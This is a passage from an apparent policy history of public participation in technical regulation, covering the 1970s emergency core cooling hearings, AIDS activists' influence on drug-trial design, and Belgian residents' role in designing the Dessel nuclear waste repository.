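The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam war and the arms race, had recently turned to nuclear safety. In July 1971 it published a report saying that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" and calling for a halt to new operating licences. Three months later it attacked the interim criteria, saying that the limit of 2300 degrees was too high, the computer programs were inadequate and parts of the criteria were too vague to mean anything.

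Some government scientists privately shared these doubts. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff feared the 2300-degree limit would not always keep the cladding from becoming brittle.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a reactor might affect could demand a hearing on its licence. If the licensing board admitted them, they became intervenors, outside parties entitled to submit evidence and question witnesses. Local groups were raising emergency cooling in one licensing case after another, and each dispute threatened to delay a plant.

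Their lawyers used this to bargain. In late November 1971, the AEC announced that it would reconsider the interim criteria in a rulemaking, a proceeding to set one general rule for all reactors. Agencies usually conducted these through written comments. The lawyers met AEC officials on 29 November, and Cherry (1971), a Chicago lawyer writing for himself and eight others, set out their offer by letter. The intervenors wanted sworn witnesses, cross-examination, the AEC's documents, power to summon witnesses and a decision based on the hearing record. In return, they would stop challenging the criteria in individual licensing cases and would divide the cross-examination among themselves. Cherry said they were seriously considering a lawsuit if the agency refused.

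In January the AEC granted much of this. Participants could question each other's witnesses and had to produce the documents they relied on. The commissioners promised to base their decision on the hearing record. The AEC did not give participants the power to summon witnesses, and it kept the presiding officer whom Cherry had asked it to replace.

About sixty groups took part together as the Consolidated National Intervenors, and the Union of Concerned Scientists handled their technical work. They faced the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of electricity companies. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), the union's own account of the hearing, describes it as the first to let the public investigate how the AEC had made its safety policy. It also points out that all three members of the hearing board were AEC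 employees, although one was also dean of engineering at the University of Virginia.

### Documents and cross-examination

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) reports that participants received well over 50,000 pages of documents, including internal memoranda that the AEC could legally have withheld, early drafts of testimony, and comments from the staff's consultants. The intervenors spent more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days questioning other participants' witnesses. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages.

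The documents showed who disagreed with the official position and about what, and the intervenors could then ask witnesses to explain. Besides thirteen witnesses of its own, the staff presented five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, a contractor that did safety research in Idaho. It conceded that some of these witnesses had disagreed with its technical views, at least at first. It also submitted the views of two of its own members who largely rejected its original position. Once these doubts were on the record, the staff could not easily ignore them. When it revised its testimony in October 1972, it published its consultants' objections and, where it still disagreed, explained why.

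The staff's statement is one side's account and stresses how generous the AEC had been. The staff complained of hostile questioning, time wasted on side issues and an atmosphere "akin to a criminal trial". The commissioners had become impatient within a month and ordered participants to concentrate on the technical content of the criteria.

The intervenors also wanted to question the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, fifteen outside experts who reviewed reactor applications for the AEC. The committee objected in a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), saying that its advice should reach the public only in written consensus reports and that no member should take part in person. Such reports can hide how much the members disagree, and readers cannot ask follow-up questions. The AEC excused the committee from testifying but allowed the intervenors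 to send it a reasonable number of written questions.

The intervenors sent 86 questions. The hearing board allowed fifteen outright and three more with limits or conditions, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered seventeen of them in October. The intervenors had asked whether the approved computer models always overestimated the temperature of the cladding, which would make them err on the side of safety. The committee said they did not, and that nobody had measured the models' safety margin in a meaningful way. It also listed thirteen aspects of the models that experiments had not yet proved cautious enough.

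The models predicted how heat would leave the fuel by using formulas for steady conditions, although conditions in an accident change from moment to moment. Another expert, L. J. Ybarrondo, thought this might not err on the side of safety. When asked about this, the committee agreed with him, but it still believed that, with careful use of the interim criteria, existing types of reactor could operate without undue risk to the public.

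### The new limits

In April 1973 the staff proposed a lower limit on cladding temperature and a new limit on oxidation. The AEC adopted both in its final rule at the end of the year.

| What the calculation must limit | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 | What the limit protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature anywhere on the cladding | 2300°F (1260°C) | 2200°F (1204°C) | Rapid embrittlement, and a reaction with steam that produces heat faster than the water removes it |
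| Oxidation at any one point | No figure | 17% of the cladding's thickness | Embrittlement that builds up over a longer time |
| Share of all the cladding that reacts with water or steam | 1% | 1% | A build-up of hydrogen, which can burn or explode |

The Oak Ridge results show why a temperature limit was not enough. Cladding that spent 35 minutes at 1950 degrees would have met both the old and new temperature limits and still could have become brittle. The 1% limit on oxidation did not prevent this either, because it applied to the whole core, and a few badly oxidised tubes would hardly affect the total. The new oxidation limit applied to the most oxidised point in the cladding.

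The staff also required owners' calculations to allow for cladding that swells or bursts and so obstructs the flow of water. For one common type of reactor, the old method had assumed that the hottest part of the core received 80% of the average flow. The safety committee had agreed, in reply to the intervenors, that this figure was arbitrary, and the staff replaced it with a more realistic calculation. Under the staff's proposal, a plant that failed the new calculation had to change how it operated, usually by running at lower power.

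In its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), the safety committee called the staff's position an improvement. It saw some evidence that less restrictive calculations would be justified, but wanted stronger proof before the AEC relaxed any requirements. It also wanted owners to improve the cooling systems, even in plants that already met the criteria.

That proof came from an experimental reactor in Idaho. According to *Seventies*, an unsigned history of reactor safety, researchers ran their first test of a large pipe break with a nuclear core in December 1978 and had completed 43 tests of various kinds by the end of 1982. The results showed that the required calculation method erred on the side of safety. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, kept the limits of 2200 degrees and 17% but let owners use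 realistic calculations instead if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within those limits.

The tests count against the claim that emergency cooling was likely to fail, but not against the intervenors' more modest argument that in 1972 nobody had good enough evidence that it would work. In safety-case terms, the intervenors succeeded more with undermining and undercutting defeaters than with rebutting ones.

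### Did the intervenors cause the change?

The decision was still open because the interim criteria were provisional, and the intervenors' technical arm had called the 2300-degree limit too high while the AEC was still defending it. It is harder to show that the intervenors caused the AEC to lower the limit. The staff attributed both new limits to data from embrittlement experiments, which the intervenors had not conducted, and said the AEC had already anticipated a combined limit on temperature and oxidation in its interim policy. Before the hearing began, Cottrell had also objected that 2300 degrees was too high.

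Even the committee's frank answers came too late to prompt the main changes. The committee signed them on 27 October 1972, a day after the date on the testimony in which the staff outlined its new position. However, the intervenors had filed their questions six weeks earlier.

The AEC already had troubling data from Oak Ridge when it chose a limit of 2300 degrees in June 1971, so data alone had not been enough to produce a stricter one. Its staff took a stricter position only after opponents had spent nine months reading its files and questioning its witnesses. By then the staff also had newer experimental results, and it might eventually have tightened the criteria without a hearing. Most likely, government scientists found the problem and the intervenors made it much harder for the agency to leave the limit unchanged. The evidence of influence is stronger here than for NASA's asteroid forum,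 although no ruling or memorandum credits the intervenors with the new limit.

The hearings may have had more effect on the AEC itself. *Seventies* calls the change in the criteria small but important. It links the hearings to a large increase in safety research and to Congress's 1974 decision to split the agency, separating regulation from promotion. Other pressures also contributed to the split, including the energy crisis and long-standing complaints about the AEC's double role.

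### What they asked for and did not get

The intervenors wanted something close to a moratorium on licensing new reactors, but they did not get it. The hearing board and the commissioners also excluded several subjects the intervenors wanted to raise, including what might cause a loss of coolant, how likely one was, what would happen if the core melted, and whether a particular manufacturer's design was adequate. The staff argued that excluding these subjects could not harm anyone, because the rule did not cover them either and people could raise them elsewhere.

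Meanwhile, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth went to court in 1973 to have twenty operating reactors shut down or run at lower power. General Electric and about nineteen electricity companies joined the case to oppose them (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The judge dismissed the case because the campaigners had not asked the AEC first. They then asked the AEC, which refused, and they appealed.

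The petitioners lost again in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, Petitioners, v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). Judge Spottswood Robinson held that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee. Most witnesses in the rulemaking had testified that the interim criteria met that standard. Robinson also argued that if critical testimony were enough to close reactors, an agency could not consider stricter rules without risking the closure of every existing plant. This is a fair point about incentives, but the ruling let the plants keep running under limits that the agency was about to tighten.

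The court also faulted Nader and Friends of the Earth for staying out of the rulemaking and then contesting the same subject outside it. Yet one of their lawyers, Myron Cherry, had negotiated the terms of the rulemaking hearing for other clients.

### How standing and scope filter challenges

To get a hearing on a reactor licence, challengers need standing and at least one admissible contention. Standing means showing that the decision could affect them, for example because they live nearby. An admissible contention is a specific objection within the scope of the case.

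The Union of Concerned Scientists had passed the first test in the case of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The second proved much harder, as Judge Carl McGowan's opinion in *Union of Concerned Scientists, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) describes. The union raised 31 contentions about safety and radiation:

| What happened to the contention | Number |
|---|---|
| The board rejected it as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit | 17 |
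| The union waived it | 3 |
| The board treated it as a challenge to AEC rules or to the emergency cooling criteria | 10 |
| The board heard evidence on it | 1 |

The board set aside the ten challenges to the rules because the union could raise them in the national rulemaking. But Pilgrim received its operating licence in September 1972, more than a year before the rulemaking finished at the end of 1973. The rulemaking also excluded questions about individual designs because those belonged in licensing cases. This made it hard to object in either proceeding that a particular plant was unsafe because the general criteria were too weak.

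The union also argued that the licensing board should check the plant's safety for itself, even on matters that nobody had disputed. McGowan disagreed, because the board's two technical members could not repeat months of work by the AEC's staff and the safety committee. Their task was to settle the disputed points and check that the earlier review had been adequate. This arrangement is practical, but a hearing may never test a weakness that the challengers miss. The challengers also had few people to look for weaknesses. Cherry had complained in 1971 that the same handful of experts had to prepare for the rulemaking while working on four licensing cases.

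### Reactor hearing rights in 2026

People with standing and an admissible contention can still obtain a hearing on a reactor licence, but they have less control over the questioning than the intervenors had in 1972. In 2004 the NRC made informal hearings the norm, and in these the licensing board questions the witnesses. The parties can suggest questions, but they can cross-examine only if the board decides that cross-examination is necessary for an adequate record.

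The NRC is now speeding up the process under a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order intended to get new reactors approved faster. In March 2026 it proposed new rules for contested hearings. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the board would decide separately whether challengers had standing and whether their contentions were admissible. The proposal would also end the board's rarely used power to admit people who lack standing, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*.

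The NRC announced the final rule on 30 October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the rule creates three tracks based on the complexity of the application. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication and applies only to hearing opportunities that open after that. It does not change the safety standards that applicants must meet.

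The NRC is changing other checks too. The law requires a hearing on some reactor licences even if nobody objects. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for these hearings from 15 May. In November the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would focus on new types of reactor and other significant safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

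Contested hearings will now start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, without waiting for the NRC's staff to finish its technical review. This could help challengers, because the staff will not yet have committed to a conclusion. But challengers will also have less of the staff's analysis to work with, and in 1972 the staff's papers revealed how much its experts disagreed.

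## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

The nuclear intervenors had bargaining power because they could delay reactor licences. People with AIDS had leverage in the late 1980s because researchers could not test a drug unless patients joined the trial and followed its rules. The intervenors wanted the AEC to demand stronger proof of safety, while AIDS activists often wanted regulators to release drugs on weaker proof, because patients were dying while they waited.

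*Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) is a sociological history, based partly on interviews, of how AIDS activists, most of them without scientific training, came to influence the design of American drug trials.

### What patients objected to

Before selling a drug, a company had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe and effective. Researchers first ran a small Phase I trial, mainly to look for harmful side effects. A Phase II trial then tested whether the drug worked, often by giving it to one group of patients and a placebo, or dummy pill, to another. Researchers assigned patients to groups at random so the groups would be alike on average. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers knew which patients were taking the drug.

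In 1986 researchers tested AZT against HIV by giving it to 145 patients and a placebo to 137. By September, 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died, and the board monitoring the results had the trial stopped. The FDA approved AZT the following March, making it the first approved drug against HIV.

Activists objected that a trial like this could succeed only if enough people on placebo died. They also objected to the ban on taking other medicines during a trial. In later AZT trials for people with HIV who had not yet developed AIDS, the ban kept participants from taking drugs that might prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest AIDS-related infection.

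Many patients could not get into a trial. At one New York site testing ddI, a drug related to AZT, researchers screened 150 people and found three who qualified. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from a viral infection, could not join a trial of a treatment for it because he had already tried another drug. Trials were also slow to start. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which ran the government's main programme of AIDS drug trials, had promised to enrol 1,000 patients by the beginning of 1987 but had enrolled 350 by April.

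Some patients who got into the trials broke the rules. In Miami they opened their capsules and tasted the powder to find out whether it was AZT, which was bitter, or the placebo, which was sweet. After the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients took their pills to chemists for analysis. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get some of the drug. Pooling made the treatment and placebo groups more alike, so a trial would need longer to detect any benefit. Researchers said that blood tests had found little cheating.

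They also had a serious argument for placebos. Douglas Richman, who helped run the first large AZT trial, pointed out that the drug had no visible effect on infections for six weeks, and its effect on survival took even longer to appear. He thought that without a placebo group, doctors would probably have noticed only the side effects and abandoned the drug.

### How activists gained credibility

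John James, a former computer programmer, started a newsletter called *AIDS Treatment News* in 1986 and urged readers to study the research for themselves. The following year, activists in New York founded ACT UP, a protest group that soon had chapters across the country. Mark Harrington, later a leading figure in its work on treatments, had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the scientific words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, who had spent twenty years as a pharmaceutical chemist, taught new recruits.

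ACT UP combined protest with study of how the FDA approved drugs. Its New York chapter prepared a 35-page handbook on the approval process before a demonstration at the agency's headquarters in October 1988. More than a thousand people demonstrated, and police arrested about 200 of them. Two weeks later, a small group of activists met FDA officials with a short list of priorities.

At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, the New York activists handed out their own research agenda. They demanded wider access to trials, more flexible rules and an end to trials that relied on counting deaths in a placebo group. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for NIAID's AIDS trials, picked up a copy. She disagreed with much of it, but thought some demands were so sensible that she was surprised her colleagues were not already meeting them. With the approval of NIAID's director,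 Anthony Fauci, she invited activists to join a working group of government statisticians.

Epstein uses "credibility" to mean the ability to win support for a claim and to be accepted as someone who can speak with authority. The activists gained it partly by learning the language of medical research, and partly by persuading researchers that they spoke for the patients the trials needed. They also linked ethical arguments to scientific ones and took sides in existing disputes among experts. *Virtual diversity* puts more weight on the activists' learning, and argues that protest may have made scientists pay attention but would have failed without enough expertise to propose workable trials.

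### Access to drugs outside trials

Officials feared that nobody would join a trial if patients could get experimental drugs elsewhere. In 1988 Martin Delaney, who ran a San Francisco group called Project Inform, told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that outside access would help trials. He argued that patients who joined only to get a drug would cheat or drop out, and so ruin the data. If those patients had another source, he said, the remaining volunteers would be more likely to follow the rules.

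Jim Eigo and other New York activists worked out a scheme called parallel track. Once a drug had passed Phase I, its maker would supply it free to some patients outside the Phase II trial. Fauci adopted the idea in June 1989. He told reporters that he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials. The eventual policy was fairly narrow. According to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*, patients eligible for a trial could not simply choose to take the drug outside it, and doctors had to be able to monitor those who did receive it for side effects.

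This is more direct evidence of influence than anything in the NASA or emergency cooling cases. The policy was still open, the activists wanted something officials had resisted, and Fauci, who made the decision, said publicly that he had changed his mind. In a later interview, *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership of the NIAID*, he described the old approach as "ill-suited" to HIV and said the activists had known it.

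It is hard to know what would have happened without AIDS activists. The FDA would likely have loosened access to unapproved drugs somewhat anyway, but probably later and in a different form. It had set up a limited access scheme in 1987, and in July 1988 it began to let patients import small quantities of these drugs for their own use. Conservatives who wanted less regulation of the drug industry were also pressing for faster access. But activists had helped create the pressure for the 1987 and 1988 changes, and *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of American AIDS policy, attributes wider access to their confrontations with officials.

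### Looser rules on entry and other medicines

Trial researchers defended strict entry rules as a way to get clean data. If everyone in a trial had similar test results and took no other medicine, fewer things could obscure the drug's effect.

David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought drug trials required more uniformity among patients than they needed. Random assignment tends to spread patients who have unusual test results or take other medicines evenly between the groups, so including them does not bias the comparison. Doctors would also prescribe an approved drug to people with abnormal results, so it was better to find out during the trial whether such people could tolerate it. A trial with more varied patients can take longer to give a clear answer, but the answer applies to more people.

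Specialists were already arguing about trial design before the activists arrived. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messiness of ordinary medicine to answer the questions doctors face. The activists gave the pragmatic side political support and practical knowledge of which trials patients would join and which rules they would ignore. Fauci thought the activists probably had a better feel for this than the researchers did.

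In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that accepted much of the activists' case. In one, Byar and other statisticians called for more flexible entry rules and for patients' organisations to help plan trials. In the other, Thomas Merigan, a trial researcher at Stanford, wrote that entry rules should be as broad as the science allowed and that nobody in a trial should go without treatment for the infections that accompany AIDS.

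The activists did not invent these reforms, many of which were already standard in cancer trials. Ellenberg said that statisticians had wanted much the same changes and expected to persuade the researchers eventually. When colleagues called Byar's article obvious, he replied that if researchers had known all this, they had not been applying it. Robert Levine, a medical ethicist at Yale, said that he had not thought of the problem of excluding people for abnormal test results until Harrington explained it. The activists strengthened one side of an existing dispute, which probably brought the change forward by some years.

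Activists and researchers influenced each other. Eigo had originally seen no need for placebos in any trial, but by 1991 he accepted them where a short trial could answer an important question.

### The pentamidine trials

In one case, patients and their doctors produced the evidence themselves. In February 1987, researchers advising NIAID rated pentamidine, a drug that patients could inhale to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, a high priority. That May, activists including Michael Callen, who had AIDS, asked Fauci to recommend the drug in federal guidelines. He refused because nobody had shown that it worked. Callen went back to New York and told his colleagues that they would have to test it.

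He sat on the board of the Community Research Initiative, which people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors had just founded to run trials in ordinary medical practices. In San Francisco, a similar network of doctors compared different doses of pentamidine and gave nobody a placebo. NIAID declined to pay for that trial, so the manufacturer and the University of California did. NIAID's own trials did not start recruiting patients until June 1988.

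FDA officials visited the New York group to check its methods and paperwork, and in 1989 the agency approved inhaled pentamidine on the data from the two community groups. Epstein reports that it had never before approved a drug solely on evidence from community-based research. The activists' role in this decision is well documented, but they did not discover the drug's promise, and NIAID would probably have tested it successfully in the end. Their contribution was to get the drug to patients sooner.

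Activists' own trials did not always go well. In 1989 Project Inform gave 42 people Compound Q, a drug derived from a Chinese cucumber, and two of them went into comas. The next year Project Inform's Martin Delaney reported cautiously hopeful results, but it was hard to tell what the drug had done because the trial had no placebo group and some participants had been taking other medicines. He admitted that getting answers took much longer than he had expected.

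### Early approval and surrogate markers

Even with looser rules, a trial that waited for patients to fall ill or die could take years. Activists therefore wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Doctors already used blood pressure this way to judge heart drugs. For HIV, the obvious candidate was the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that declines as the disease progresses.

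Ellenberg pointed out that although a low CD4 count predicts that an untreated patient will become ill, a drug that raises the count may not keep the patient well. Some drugs for irregular heartbeat had recently improved the accepted marker while tripling the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest. In safety-case terms, her objection was an undercutting defeater, because the conclusion could be wrong even if the measurements were accurate.

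In February 1991 an FDA advisory committee unanimously endorsed CD4 counts as a marker for drugs of the same type as AZT. That July it voted five to two to recommend ddI. By April 1992 researchers had finished a larger trial, and the committee concluded that ddI's effect on CD4 counts had correctly predicted a benefit to patients.

Encouraged by this, the committee voted eight to three for a third drug, ddC, to be taken with AZT. Part of the evidence was a study of 56 patients with no control group. The FDA approved the combination in June under a new policy called accelerated approval, which let a company start selling a drug on condition that it carried out further studies. Activists, mainly in San Francisco, had proposed such a policy, and the drug industry's political allies wanted it too. Some New York activists had worried that it would make good data harder to collect. Deborah Cotton,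 a Harvard doctor who voted against both drugs, warned that doctors could end up with many treatments and no way to tell which ones worked.

The results of the follow-up trial of the combination came out in June 1993. Among patients on AZT, 42% had become seriously ill or died, compared with 43% of those on ddC and 39% of those on both, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients had already been taking AZT, so their virus may have become resistant to it. The trial did not show whether the combination would help people who had never taken AZT.

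When the lead researcher, Margaret Fischl, emphasised a subgroup that seemed to have done better, activists in the audience accused her of searching the data for a success. Statisticians commonly raise this objection, and Ellenberg approved of it.

### The Concorde trial

Two months earlier, there had been a bigger shock about when people with HIV should start taking AZT. In August 1989, American researchers had stopped a trial in people without symptoms after an average of 55 weeks, because 33 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the lower of two doses. The FDA then approved AZT for people without symptoms whose CD4 counts were below 500. British, Irish and French researchers thought the long-term benefit was uncertain and carried on with a similar trial called Concorde.

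| Concorde, preliminary results, April 1993 | AZT at once | AZT only after symptoms appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 877 | 872 |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 93% |
| Effect on CD4 counts | Larger rise | Smaller rise |

Progression to AIDS did not differ significantly either. Patients who started AZT early had higher CD4 counts but were no healthier. The comparison was imperfect, because 282 people in the second group had chosen to start AZT early after the American results came out, and the trial used twice the dose that had since become standard. But when American researchers followed up the participants in their own trial, they also found that the early benefit faded and that starting sooner did not help people live longer.

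Activists were only partly responsible for the premature confidence in early treatment. The American trial ended because of its interim results, and officials decided how AZT could be used. Some activists, especially in New York, had always distrusted the drug. But Project Inform had strongly promoted early treatment. Martin Hirsch, who helped oversee the American trials, recalled that researchers would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld the results. Ian Weller, who led Concorde in Britain, concluded that researchers should not stop trials too early, whatever the pressure.

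The results weakened the activists' position on surrogate markers. CD4 counts had been a good guide for ddI but a poor one for early AZT, so the FDA had taken a larger risk with ddC than many activists had admitted. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* concludes that early access did not necessarily bring patients the best outcomes. Accelerated approval did require studies that could expose a mistake, but the FDA might not have acted on them. Epstein doubts that it could have withdrawn one of only three available HIV drugs.

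### Who spoke for patients

NIAID's trial researchers decided in closed meetings which studies to fund. Activists forced their way into one meeting in late 1989, and a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990. Fauci then opened the meetings and gave 22 community representatives seats on the researchers' committees, including the executive committee.

These seats widened a division that was already forming. Activists who had spent years studying trials could debate with researchers, while newer members struggled to follow. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz called the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. Most of the experts were well-educated white men. Women in ACT UP's New York chapter had needed a sit-in to get a meeting with officials their male colleagues saw routinely, and some proposed a six-month halt to all such meetings. Harrington and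 others left to form a smaller organisation, the Treatment Action Group. Chapters elsewhere split too, often over whether to focus on getting new drugs or also fight inequality in health care.

The federal trials had a similar bias:

| Group | Share of American AIDS cases | Share of participants in NIAID's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino people | 42% | 20% |
| People who injected drugs | 28% | 11% |
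| Women | 9.8% | 6.7% |

The *Los Angeles Times* published the first two comparisons in 1989, and New York activists presented the third in 1991. The activists argued that the official count also missed many women with AIDS because the definition of the disease relied on infections seen in gay men.

Looser entry rules could not remove every barrier to joining a trial. Five of the thirteen cities with the most AIDS cases had no federal trial centre. Many black Americans distrusted medical research because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left black men with syphilis untreated. Other barriers did come from the rules, but the best-known activists were not the people most likely to notice them. Trials routinely turned away anyone with raised liver enzymes, which are common in people with haemophilia. Jonathan Wadleigh, who had haemophilia and was often the only straight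 man at ACT UP's meetings in Boston, challenged that rule.

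## Local partnerships and the design of Belgium's nuclear waste repository

Residents of Dessel and Mol, two neighbouring Belgian municipalities, helped design a nuclear waste repository before anyone had decided where to build it. They had a budget and paid staff for this work, whereas AIDS activists taught themselves trial design in their own time and had to force their way into meetings. The two municipal councils could also refuse to host the repository.

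The repository is for short-lived waste of low or intermediate radioactivity, such as contaminated wall surfaces from dismantled nuclear plants. Almost all of the waste's radioactivity will be gone after 300 years, although traces of longer-lived substances will remain.

### Why choosing a site by technical criteria failed

Belgium dumped this waste at sea until 1982. After an international moratorium the following year, its waste agency, ONDRAF/NIRAS, had to look for a site on land. In 1994 the agency published a list of 98 zones where the geology looked suitable for a surface repository, and every local council on the list rejected the plan (Hooft, Bergmans and colleagues, 2002). In *Local Partnerships*, Hooft, who worked for the agency, and her co-authors admit that the agency had thought, "maybe rather naively", that a technically good site would cause no problems.

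The waste agency then tried to add social and economic factors to its method for ranking the sites, but could not find a satisfactory way to model them. The ranking could identify places where a repository might be safe, but the agency could not use it to explain to the people of one village why they should take the whole country's waste.

In January 1998 the government ruled out extending temporary storage of the waste and told the waste agency to look for a site in the four existing nuclear zones and in any municipality that volunteered. The agency decided to do detailed studies only where the local council agreed. Bergmans (2008), in *Stakeholder Participation and Voluntary Siting in Radioactive Waste Disposal in Belgium*, calls this approach semi-voluntary because a nuclear municipality could not refuse a preliminary study.

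### How the partnerships worked

Researchers from two universities designed the partnerships in consultation with the waste agency and local people. Dessel founded its partnership, STOLA (later renamed STORA), in September 1999, and Mol founded MONA the following February.

| | STOLA, Dessel | MONA, Mol |
|---|---|---|
| Population of the municipality | 8,500 | 31,000 |
| Assembly members from local politics | 11 | 15 |
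| Assembly members from social, cultural and environmental groups | 9 | 12 |
| Assembly members from local business and other economic groups | 8 | 8 |
| Assembly members from the waste agency | 1 | 1 |
| Members of working groups | 60 | 62 |
| Average attendance at working groups | 65% | 62% |

Each partnership had four working groups, on the repository's location and design, environment and health, safety, and local development. Individual residents could join them alongside members of local organisations. Nobody was paid to attend, but each partnership employed two full-time coordinators.

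The waste agency offered each partnership about €250,000 a year for salaries, running costs, site visits and advice. It also paid for the main safety research and usually for second opinions. STOLA hired a professor of hydrogeology to challenge the waste agency's experts, and MONA hired a civil engineering consultant to examine the plans. Each partnership needed only three annual payments over nearly five years.

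The waste agency had one vote in each assembly, plus a veto over anything technically unfeasible. Each partnership could recommend accepting the repository, with conditions, or refusing it. The municipal council then decided whether to put the municipality forward.

A third partnership, in Fleurus and Farciennes, showed that municipalities could refuse the repository. Its members recommended hosting it, but the ruling majority in Fleurus feared opposition from the local green party and withdrew. Farciennes reluctantly followed, because the site crossed the boundary between the two municipalities. The councils in Dessel and Mol volunteered, and in June 2006 the government chose Dessel.

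### What residents changed in the design

People in both municipalities worried about groundwater, which lies only one or two metres below the surface at the Dessel site. Water that got into the repository could carry radioactive substances out. The waste agency had proposed raising the building. STOLA instead suggested adding a basement that would act as a "drip-tray" and let inspectors look for leaks. According to Bergmans, the agency accepted the change.

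The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Long-term Radiological Safety of a Surface Disposal Facility for Low-level Waste* (2012) describes a detailed design that kept the idea. The waste will go into large concrete boxes, which workers will fill with mortar and stack inside concrete bunkers called modules. Each module sits above a low space with 156 columns, one beneath each stack. Drains lead from the module to an inspection gallery, from which robots can enter the space. After further study of the climate and the water table, the waste agency also restored the raised base, a two-metre layer of sand and cement beneath the modules and their inspection rooms.

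The basement helps people detect failures in the barriers above while repairs are still possible, although it does not keep water out itself. It is the kind of plan for surprises that Wynne said people wanted from officials.

According to the 2012 review, the partnerships also proposed the fixed steel roof and the concrete packages, and their requirements included a period of active control after closure. All four features were still in the plans that the waste agency presented to parliament in September 2025 (Ravyts, 2025, *Stand van zaken aangaande de uitvoering van de oppervlakteberging*).

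| What the partnerships wanted | Purpose | Plan in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection space under the modules | To check for water and unexpected cracks | The waste agency will fill it in about 50 years after putting on the final cover |
| Fixed steel roof | To protect the modules from the weather while workers fill them | A permanent cover of several layers will replace it around 2080 |
| Concrete packages for the waste | To contain radioactive substances and shield people from radiation | The waste agency has built a factory for the boxes and a plant to fill them |
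| Control after closure | To detect leaks once nobody can inspect the repository from inside | Staff will monitor the surroundings, especially groundwater, for 250 to 300 years |

The partnerships' influence on these plans is fairly clear. When the government chose Dessel, it told the waste agency to develop the project Dessel had proposed. The agency's safety report then listed the partnerships' requirements among the conditions the design had to meet.

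### What reviewers and the regulator thought

The government asked the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency to review the safety case before the waste agency applied for a licence. The seven reviewers found the long-term safety strategy and assessment "in the main, credible and robust", but they had reservations about the inspection space, which only robots could enter because its rooms and openings were too small for people. They thought the safety report should have explained the benefits and drawbacks of this space more fully.

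The reviewers also pointed out that drains beneath the waste would give only indirect evidence about the cover above it. They recommended considering a system to collect water just under the cover's clay layers, which would reveal leaks sooner. They encouraged research into filling the inspection rooms at closure with a material that could trap escaping radioactive substances. The filled rooms would act as another barrier, but people could no longer inspect the repository from inside.

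Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC, had to decide separately whether the design met Belgian rules. The waste agency applied for a licence in 2013, and FANC responded with more than 300 questions. To answer them, the agency had to completely rework its safety assessments, and it did not finish adding the answers to the safety case until 2018. FANC (2019) says the inspection rooms and drains would allow any water seeping through to be detected, although it expected none in normal operation. The regulator's scientific council gave its final approval in 2023, and the government issued the licence that May, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Contractor selected for Belgian LLW/ILW facility*. FANC therefore accepted a design that included the inspection space, but this does not show that it thought the space made the repository safer.

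Prime Minister Bart De Wever laid the first stone on 18 September 2025. The contractors are due to finish the first eight of 34 modules in early 2029, and the waste agency expects to start filling them in 2030. The agency estimates the total cost at €2.6 billion in 2021 prices, including 350 years of operation. It will take decades to find out how useful the inspection space is.

### Did local benefits buy consent?

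Each partnership designed a package of local benefits along with the repository. The waste agency promised not to start building unless it could guarantee that package. The package for Dessel and Mol includes a fund of €180 million in 2024 prices, a permanent local fund that can spend its returns above inflation on community projects, and a visitor and community centre with a restaurant and a park. Officials told parliament that there would have been no repository without public support, and that the benefits were meant to keep that support in future generations.

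The waste agency therefore openly used money to help win consent. The objection that the money was an inducement is strongest in Farciennes, one of the poorest municipalities in Belgium, where people took part largely because they hoped for local development. Even there, a committee of independent local experts checked the agency's site study before residents began planning how to use the benefits. Fleurus rejected the repository despite a substantial benefits package.

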